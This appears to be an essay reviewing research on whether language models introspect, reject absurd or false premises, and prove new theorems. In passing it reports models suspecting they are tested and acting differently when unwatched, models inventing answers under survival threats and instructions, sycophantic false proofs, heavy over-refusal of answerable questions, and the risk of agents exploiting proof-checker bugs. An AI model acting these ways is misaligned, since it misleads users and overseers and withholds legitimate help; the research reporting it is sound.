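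*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests whether a model's report and its behaviour have the same cause inside the network. Accurate reports appeared much later in training than the behaviour they described. This counts against the simple explanation that a general tendency towards risk produces both, since such a tendency should affect choices and descriptions at about the same time.

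Models also often suspect that they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Claude Opus 4.6. Such suspicion complicates every behavioural result, because a model may act differently when it isn't being watched.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

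In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the answer at about 92. A parallel route works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together, they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens.

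The explanation describes a valid way to add, so nobody could have told from reading it that the model had used a different method. The model had learned to do sums and had separately learned how people explain them. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, told Scientific American that people may not know how they do sums in their heads either. That's a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't make the explanation accurate. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some philosophers and psychologists think that human introspection is itself an elaborate illusion.

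Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, raise the same objection to a model's description of how it wrote a "creative" piece. They don't count this as introspection, but they do accept a more modest case, in which a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the surrounding program picks each token. A model can guess its temperature from how odd its own text is. The setting does cause the report, but only through text that anyone could read, so under the stricter definition used here this is also inference rather than introspection.

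### Changing the state without changing the text

To tell introspection from inference, researchers need to separate a model's internal state from everything the model could read about it. They can compare the model with a well-informed outsider. More directly, they can change the internal state without changing the text, then check whether the model's report changes to match. Lindsey published the best-known experiments of the second kind in October 2025.

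1. Record the network's activity when someone asks it to talk about bread, and subtract its average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. On some trials, add the bread pattern to the activity at one layer while the model processes the question and answers it. On the others, add nothing.
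4. Count a success only if the model claims to detect a thought before it mentions bread, and then names bread or something close to it.

The last condition matters because a model can learn about an injection by reading its own output. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, then compared its state to "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheatres.

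With the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. Lindsey also checked whether injections simply made the model say "yes" more often, and found that they didn't on unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". But when Lindsey didn't tell the model what to look for and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

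Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing an ability a model might use. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's internal activity before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the answer depended on the model's earlier internal state.

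### Detecting an oddity or identifying a thought

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two very large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 54 percent of its usable replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled the right answer. It seems instead to have detected that something was odd and then guessed the concept. Some correct guesses may also have come directly from the injection, since adding a pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely.

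The injections also caused some false claims. At one setting, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to agree explains only part of the effect.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models could tell an injection from a different kind of oddity. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not directly alter its internal activity. The table shows what a model would report under different mechanisms.

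| What the researchers change | Access to internal changes | Inference from text | Detection of anything odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No injection | No injection | No injection |
| Internal activity only | Injection | No injection | Injection |
| Prompt only | No injection | Injection | Injection |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, like Claude, could tell injected trials from untouched ones, but they also classified many gaslight trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added the option of answering that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These results best fit the last column of the table. The control is a little harsh, because a prompt about an obsession also changes the network's activity, so a model might correctly detect an unusual state and mistake only its source. Singh and colleagues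 accept that a real self-monitor could make that mistake. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, which is a weaker claim than saying that models can't introspect.

Other studies test whether models can tell where an injection happened. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text. Three small models picked the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Writing the concept's name at that position, with no injection, didn't have the same effect. The researchers also found one or two components in each network that helped select the reported position. When they redirected those components to another position, the models most often reported the new position.

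The reports do depend on the injected state, but locating an injection may not take much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences and trained a simple probe to find which one. In a fully pretrained model with 32 billion weights, the probe was right 99 percent of the time and the model 90 percent. Early in training, the probe scored 98 percent while the model was still guessing. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe scored 37 percent, compared with 11 percent expected by chance. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model could learn to detect it without having any access to how it does arithmetic.

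### How much models hide

The low scores may partly reflect how developers train models to talk about themselves, in which case the models may be more capable than the scores suggest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. The finished model gave no false alarms but detected only 11 percent of injections. When the researchers removed the direction in its activity that produces refusals, detection rose to 64 percent and false alarms to 7 percent. They attribute this to training that teaches models to deny having thoughts, which suppresses true reports as well as false ones.

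Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, got a similar improvement without changing the network. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation, then asked a Qwen model whether this had happened. The answer was almost always no, although the model's middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection that faded before the output. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the document had only made the model more likely to answer yes, false alarms should have risen more.

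Other changes of wording lower the success rate. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) asked models that take in images to distinguish injected concepts from things in a picture. Removing one sentence that explained the difference between thoughts and images cut the success rate from 35 to 10 percent. Asking about the injected concept before the visible one cut it to zero. A person's ability to tell a thought from a picture doesn't usually depend on which one you ask about first.

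In *LLM Introspection* (2026), Shiller repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models, and that companies with access to stronger models must now show that theirs are different. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is one attempt. It reports that Claude can describe one small set of its internal representations and has much less access to the rest. That could explain how the same model might report an injected thought but misdescribe its arithmetic.

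### A harder test of self-knowledge

In the injection experiments, models' self-reports partly followed changes inside the network. Such a result had seemed likely to refute the sceptics, but the test turned out to be too easy, because a model can pass it by detecting a large disturbance that would never occur in ordinary use. A better test would use self-reports about states that the model relies on to do its work.

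Researchers could train a leading model to choose between flats using random weights for ceiling height, noise and light, as in Plunkett's experiment. They would then ask the model how much each feature matters in its choices. A near-copy of the model, trained only on records of those choices, would answer the same question about the original. The researchers would then change how much weight the original network gives to noise, without showing it any new choices, and ask again. They would repeat the test for something nobody had trained the model to report, such as how it adds two numbers.

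If the model beat its near-copy, and its reports about noise changed with its choices while its reports about light stayed the same, sceptics should accept that it has some access to its own dispositions. Success with the arithmetic would be much stronger evidence, because the model could always give the schoolbook answer, which would be wrong. If the near-copy kept matching the model over two or three generations of models, believers in scaling should concede that apparent self-knowledge is mostly good guessing.

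Scale has not reliably improved self-knowledge so far. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models Lindsey tested, but performance among the others was only loosely related to general ability. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would pass, except within the Claude family. Most of these models are now well behind the leading ones, so the trend could have changed. But nothing in the evidence suggests that self-knowledge improves as steadily as programming ability. One would expect this if predicting human text requires little self-representation.

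## Rejecting absurd premises

A model that accurately represents the world and the limits of its own knowledge should detect when a question makes no sense. A system that merely continues text might answer anyway, because in human writing an answer usually follows a question. Sceptics therefore expected absurd questions to expose a lack of understanding.

### Walking across the English Channel

In June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender published a list of such questions in The Economist, with GPT-3's answers. GPT-3 gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt for the second time. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea.

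The Channel question was a poor choice because it has a sensible answer. In 2015, a Sudanese refugee walked almost the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours. A more serious problem was that nothing in the prompt suggested GPT-3 could object. If Hofstadter and Bender asked all their questions in one session, each invented answer also made another more likely, because the model was continuing a text that already contained such answers.

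Someone soon posted a reply online. They had changed the prompt to tell GPT-3 that some questions might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". They flipped a coin before each question to decide whether to ask a real one or one of Hofstadter and Bender's. GPT-3 reliably told the two kinds apart on the only attempt.

This was a good answer to the claim that GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense at all, but the warning also made the task much easier. Suppose one question in 10,000 is normally nonsense. To become 80 percent sure that a particular question is nonsense, a reader needs evidence that is about 40,000 times more likely to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. If the reader has been led to expect that one question in three is nonsense, evidence that is 8 times more likely is enough. A simple method could supply evidence that strong. For example,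 "Obama" and "prime number" seldom appear in the same sensible question, so a program that understood neither term could reject questions that combine them.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was rejecting unusual questions. He tested it on about two dozen questions, most of them sensible but odd. He also changed the prompt so that GPT-3 could say "I don't know", because people may say "yo be real" to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer.

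GPT-3 dismissed three sensible questions as nonsense, including whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. By Davis's count, it said "I don't know" to nine others that could be answered from general knowledge, five of them quite easy, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It gave seven definite answers, five of them correct. Davis concluded that it did better than chance at sorting the questions but was "certainly not reliable", and warned that the sample was very small. In another trial with similar questions, GPT-3 did much better when it generated 20 answers and kept the most likely one, though it still dismissed the question of whether ten elephants would fit in a Tesla.

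When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users found that it handled Hofstadter and Bender's examples without a special prompt. Hofstadter had changed his mind by the middle of 2023. He said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and that he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He now feared that AI would soon eclipse humanity. His reversal is better evidence of how far the newer models exceeded his expectations than of whether absurd questions are a good test.

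### Two ways to be wrong

A model that rejects every question would get a perfect score on a test that contains only absurd ones. Testers therefore need to measure both how many absurd questions a model rejects and how many sensible ones it wrongly rejects. Even a low rate of wrong rejections matters when absurd questions are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 questions are absurd, and that a model rejects 90 percent of those and 3 percent of the rest. It will rightly reject 9 questions and wrongly reject about 30, so more than three quarters of its rejections will be mistaken.

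Three tests measured both rates. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) gave small open models real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rested on false assumptions. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests for recommendations. The requests in each pair differed only in whether a premise was flawed. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on a personal device, using 110 questions with false premises (about things that don't exist, for example) and 150 answerable ones.

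| Test | Flawed questions caught | Sound questions wrongly rejected | How many times likelier an objection is if the question is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner, one model told to check premises | 74% | 57% | 1.3 |
| *RPCBench*, 11 models together | 49.5% | 0.55% | 90 |
| *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, one model | 30.9% | 0.7% | 44 |

The objections of Wagner's model carry almost no information, even though it has the best result in the first column of figures. The models in the other two tests miss many false premises but are nearly always right when they object. The pairs in *RPCBench* are especially useful because a model can't tell the flawed request from the sound one by spotting an odd mixture of words. But the sound questions in these tests are mostly ones people might ordinarily ask, so the low rates of wrong rejection might not hold for questions like Davis's, which sound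 absurd but aren't.

### Nonsense in technical language

The best-known current test is Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, which has 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real technical terms and 13 techniques for disguising the nonsense, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it can't apply. Three AI models grade each answer green if it clearly rejects the premise, amber if it raises some problem but still goes along with the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid.

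According to Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, the share of green answers in the spring of 2026 ranged from 2 to 91 percent across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78 percent, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each got 48 percent. Longer reasoning didn't reliably raise the score, and in several model families it lowered it. Arena suggests that reasoning training trains models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra computation to construct an answer rather than to check whether the question makes sense.

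Gostev's own page for the test, *BullshitBench v2* (petergpt, 2026), added a result for the chat version of GPT-5.5 on May 7. It gave 34 green answers, 39 amber and 27 red. Its score could therefore be 34 percent or 73 percent, depending on whether one asks how often it clearly rejected the premise or how often it raised any problem. (All these models are now well behind the leading ones.)

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique named after the test it examines, argues that the test measures whether a model objects, although the test's charts label this "detection". One question was about the "Fiduciary Intensity" of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash said that this isn't a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges graded the answer as a complete failure, the same grade they would give a model that had noticed nothing.

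Orbis searched the red answers for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in about 6 percent. That figure is rough because a program matched the phrases and no person read all the answers. It is probably too low, since the same phrases appeared in only about a third of the green answers, where the models had plainly detected the nonsense. But this doesn't show how many of the other red answers came from models that had detected a problem.

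The critique also suggests that answer length could explain the effect of reasoning. Claude models wrote slightly shorter answers when they reasoned, while other models wrote longer ones, and the judges had to mark an answer down if the help in it outweighed the objection. Longer answers tended to score lower, with a moderate correlation (−0.38), so length may explain part of the effect. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro rejected a legal question outright when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it called the same question "magnificent" and synthesised an answer. Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second answer. That reading seems generous, because whatever the model had noticed, its answer would have left the user thinking that the question made sense.

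So a red grade is reasonable if the aim is to protect users, but it is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding. BullshitBench also has the flaw that Davis pointed out in 2022. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score.

### False theorems and missing information

False theorems make a cleaner test because the premise is certainly wrong. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, had a model turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked and refined them, leaving 501 problems. In one, the original task was to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the altered task was to show that a nonzero solution exists, when none does.

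GPT-5 wrote a "proof" of the false statement 28.5 percent of the time. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Gemini 3 Pro did so 33.1 percent of the time and DeepSeek V3.1 70.1 percent. These errors came partly from a lack of mathematical ability. On the problems that asked for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.2 percent of the false versions when it couldn't solve the original problem, but only 20.8 percent when it could.

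Petrov and colleagues think the models were also deferring to the user. Qwen3-4B, a much weaker model, accepted 55.5 percent of the false statements when they asked it for a proof, but it usually succeeded when they asked it to disprove them. This shows that it could often do the necessary mathematics. It doesn't show that the model had detected the error when it wrote the false proof, because a request to disprove a statement implies that the statement is probably false.

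The newest results are much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test in which models must try to prove conjectures that recent papers have refuted. In the August edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, while the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes did. The wording "try to prove" makes it easier to admit failure than "prove" does, and a model can avoid a false claim by saying that it got stuck, without noticing that the statement is false. Even so, GPT-6.1 Sol's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models always supply whatever the question seems to call for.

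Other questions have no answer because they leave out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets that included false premises, missing details and questions whose answers nobody knows. Larger models did little better, and training a model to reason made it 24 percent less likely, on average, to withhold an answer when it should. This happened even in mathematics and science, which the training had covered. Those models are now old, and the results for GPT-6.1 Sol suggest that the effect of reasoning training is not permanent.

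*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) also found that neither scale nor longer reasoning helped models decide when to refuse, though particular kinds of training did. Some models refused over 60 percent of the questions they could have answered. This supports the view that a developer can train a model to object more or less often, largely regardless of how much it knows.

An instruction can also change how often a model objects. A 2026 experiment with 11 models began as a test of whether threats to a model's survival would make it deceive people. Some prompts ended with an instruction to answer every question with a letter, followed by "Do not refuse to answer or claim insufficient information." With that instruction, 8 of the 11 models invented answers to questions they would otherwise have recognised as unanswerable, even when a harmless message about a quality audit replaced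 the threat. Without the instruction, the threats had almost no effect.

DeepSeek V4 Pro normally recognised all the unanswerable questions. With the threat and the instruction together, it recognised only 15.7 percent of them, yet its accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed. It clearly hadn't lost the ability to recognise an unanswerable question. The instruction had forbidden it to say so, and it guessed, as a student would who had to mark one of four boxes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely ignored the instruction, which is useful if the user needs the truth, but doesn't show that they understood the questions better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

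### How long Armstrong took to walk home

Suppose a tester asks how long Neil Armstrong took to walk home from the Moon. A model that misses the absurdity might answer "about three days", which is roughly how long the flight took. A model that detects the absurdity but plays along might give the same answer, or calculate that walking 384,400 kilometres at 5 kilometres an hour would take nearly nine years nonstop. A model that rejects the premise would answer that Armstrong came home in a spacecraft.

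The first two models can give identical answers, so the tester has to ask more. The table shows what each would probably say.

| What the tester does | Misses the absurdity | Notices and plays along | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only the original question | "About three days" | "About three days", or a joke | "He flew" |
| Asks separately how Armstrong got home | "In a spacecraft" | "In a spacecraft" | "In a spacecraft" |
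| Warns that some questions rest on false assumptions | Still gives a time, or also rejects odd but sensible questions | Rejects this question and answers the sensible ones | Rejects this question and answers the sensible ones |
| Orders the model always to give a number | "About three days" | Gives a number | Gives a number, or objects anyway |

The second row matters because a model can know that Armstrong flew and still not use that knowledge when it reads the question. Many people likewise answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know that Noah built it.

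The warning best distinguishes the first two models, but it may also prompt a model to check something it would otherwise have missed. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out what happened without the warning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models do register internally that a problem has no solution, but their answers often omit this.

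Wagner found a weaker signal of the same kind in the questions from Reddit. Given one question with a false premise and one with a sound premise, probes picked out the false one 69 to 78 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Using the model's confidence in its answer gave 50 to 58 percent, and a program that looked only at the words in the question got 59 percent. When Wagner used a probe to decide which questions a model should challenge, the share of its challenges that were justified tripled. The models evidently held some information about which premises were false but didn't use it well, much as they hold maps they don't use. At those rates, they must also have missed many false premises altogether.

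### A fair version

Rejecting an absurd premise requires both knowledge and willingness to object. The stronger models' scores probably depend more on willingness. The nearly twofold gap on BullshitBench between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the lower-scoring GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be explained by differences in knowledge alone. In another test, one added instruction made DeepSeek V4 Pro stop recognising unanswerable questions. Knowledge matters more where the subject is difficult, as in BrokenMath. A low score is therefore weak evidence for Hofstadter's original claim unless the testers have ruled out politeness and obedience as causes.

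A fair test would measure knowledge and willingness separately.

1. People write new questions in sets of three after the models' training ends. Each set uses nearly the same words for an absurd question, an odd but sensible one and an ordinary one. The Moon question could go with one about how long it would take to walk as far as the Moon is away, and one about how long Armstrong's flight home took.
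2. The testers first check in separate conversations that each model knows the relevant facts. Muhamed and colleagues did something similar by starting from questions that all their leading models could answer, so that they could attribute later failures to the flaws they had introduced.
3. Each model takes the test with no special instruction, with a warning that some questions may rest on false assumptions, and with an order always to answer. In the first version, only about one question in fifty is absurd, so that a model can't succeed by expecting nonsense.
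4. Judges give one mark for any sign that the model noticed the problem and another for making the problem clear to the user, regardless of length. People check a sample of the judges' decisions.
5. A group of people who know the same facts take the test under the same instructions.

If leading models reject as many of the absurd questions as careful people do, and wrongly reject no more of the odd but sensible ones, sceptics should stop using such questions as evidence that something is missing. This result would be most convincing if the models were given no warning and if it held for new questions over two or three generations of models. If the models do well only after the warning, they have the knowledge but don't reliably apply it unless warned, and believers in scaling should expect larger models to close that gap. The sceptics would be helped most if models still accepted the absurd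 questions after the warning, despite having all the knowledge needed to reject them, because neither a tendency to please the user nor an instruction to answer would then explain the failure.

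## Original mathematical proofs

When GPT-6.1 Sol responds that it can't prove a false theorem, it may have got stuck rather than detected that the theorem is false. A correct proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before is much stronger evidence of reasoning, because there was no published proof the model could have memorized.

A computer can also do much of the judging. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the user states a theorem and writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, begins with the theorem that 2 = 2. Typing "sorry" in place of the proof makes the goal disappear as if the theorem were finished, but "sorry" only marks a proof that someone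 still has to write. Lean tracks these gaps, and anyone can print a list of the unproved assumptions behind a theorem.

Someone who hears that an AI system has proved something new should still ask five questions:

1. Is the proof correct?
2. Does the formal statement say what people meant?
3. Is the result new?
4. How much did people contribute?
5. Does the proof bring a new idea?

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems all have known solutions. That October, GPT-5 found solutions in the literature to several problems from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. This was useful because the list's keeper didn't know about them, but people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved open problems. By January 2026, according to Lean's timeline, people and AI systems working together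 had proved some Erdős problems that really were open. In February, AI systems solved some of the ten questions in the First Proof challenge, which came from mathematicians' own research and had unpublished answers. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* discusses the challenge. Fortune (2026) reported that by July, Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

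### What a computer check covers

Even a correct formal proof can prove the wrong thing. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempted proof. A different mistake in the statement could make a hard theorem trivial, and then Lean would accept the proof.

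An expert can spot Buzzard's mistake at once, but mistakes are harder to spot in statements that depend on long definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. The best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem.

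| What can go wrong | An example | How people check |
|---|---|---|
| The statement means something else | Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros allowed | An expert reads the statement and its definitions |
| The proof has a gap | "Sorry" in place of a proof | List the assumptions the theorem depends on |
| The kernel has a bug | Lean had one in 2026 | Run several independently written checkers |
| The formal proof differs from the written one | OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow | Someone compares the two |

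The example in the last row comes from a paper by Bastounis and colleagues, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof didn't match its written one. The theorem could still be true, but the Lean check gave no evidence about whether the written argument worked.

Kernel bugs became a more serious worry once AI systems were writing enormous proofs, because an agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to do the mathematics. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs that people found with AI's help in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit one unless asked to, but he still wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

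### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on more than 370 of them, or about 9 percent.

Knowing how many problems the model failed to solve makes its successes easier to judge. A model that could solve only one such problem in a thousand would have solved about four. But open problems range from famous ones to ones hardly anyone has tried, so we can't infer that the model would solve 9 percent of the problems mathematicians care about most.

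OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. When Xena discussed the release on November 12, the number withdrawn was still three, or 0.4 percent of the total. More papers may contain errors, since an error is found only if someone reads the paper closely enough. A blogger quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) found most of the papers hard to read, even for experts.

About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. Having Lean code doesn't mean that Lean has checked a paper's main theorem. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks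 to fail.

Novelty is harder to judge than correctness. Howlett, in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, mentions AI's tendency to copy mathematicians' results and present them as its own. A theorem can also be new even though people supplied most of its ideas. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on September 8, hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted progress he had made with Alpöge. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, report that the announcement started a debate about how to divide credit between people and machines. Settling such questions for 722 papers will take far longer than generating the papers did.

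A single prompt leaves little room for human help. People chose the 4,000 problems but didn't guide the model through the proofs. This is the best evidence from the autumn that a model can routinely prove new theorems without an expert's guidance.

### An algorithm that almost nobody expected

Many of OpenAI's manuscripts concern questions that few people had strong views about. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was an exception, because hundreds of papers had assumed it was true.

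The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that can be pictured as n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions such as "switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". Each condition involves at most three switches, and the goal is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the conditions. 凤凰网's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) compares the puzzle to opening a combination lock. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Methods cleverer than trying every setting needed fewer steps, but the number still grew exponentially with n.

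In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that there is some constant c greater than 0 such that, whatever the method, the hardest puzzles take at least about 2^(cn) steps. The claim is about the worst case, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this. The $o(n)$ in the title means that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows. To illustrate, if the exponent were $\sqrt{n}$, 10,000 switches would take $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{10{,}000}$. The algorithm also counts all the solutions, which is harder than determining whether one exists. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that a refutation doesn't prove that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

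This result is especially hard to reconcile with the view that a language model only produces likely continuations of text. The likely continuation of a paper on 3-SAT would have assumed the hypothesis and derived something from it. If the model had merely absorbed the opinions in its training data, nothing would have led it to look for the algorithm, let alone find it.

凤凰网 reports that, according to Anthropic's paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human intervention. This claim covers the central idea, but people still ran the model and decided what to publish. Самойлова (2026) reports in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that OpenAI's model reached the refutation independently and that the companies announced their results on the same day. Two independent discoveries make a lucky accident unlikely and suggest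 that the necessary tools were already in the literature but had not been combined in the right way.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof in Lean covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. Anthropic's paper discloses that AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Copies of one model may well overlook the same discrepancy. This is a reason for caution about the printed text, but the exponential time hypothesis is false either way. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people had evidently understood enough of the argument to improve it.

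### A failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. A zero of this function is an input for which the output is 0. The hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

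In the summer of 2026, a team at Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the problem. According to Howlett's article, Claude soon abandoned the hypothesis and turned to the related question of what share of the zeros can be shown to lie on the line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent do, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. It tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated the vetting to 60 other Claude agents. The people involved did little more than tell it to keep going.

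James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one. He also saw no way to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a proof that 100 percent of the zeros lie on the critical line would allow exceptions, because a few zeros off the line would be 0 percent of an infinite total.

### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

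On November 20, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof and a proof of a more general hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had been combining two ideas from a "toy setting", a much simpler relative of the problem, and steered the work towards a setting in the real problem where they might apply. From then on, Claude increasingly took the lead. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that it produced tens of surprising suggestions, some of which relied on areas of mathematics he had little expertise in.

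Alpöge's timeline starts on October 6, with a result OpenAI announced that day, and ends on November 16, with the general hypothesis. So the crucial steps took about six weeks, and one of the starting points came from a rival company's AI.

Nobody knows whether Claude could have done it without Alpöge. It failed in the summer with only encouragement and succeeded in the autumn with an expert. The expert may have made the difference, but by the autumn there were also new published ideas to build on, and the model may have improved. To measure Alpöge's contribution, Anthropic would have to give the same model the same literature and let it work alone.

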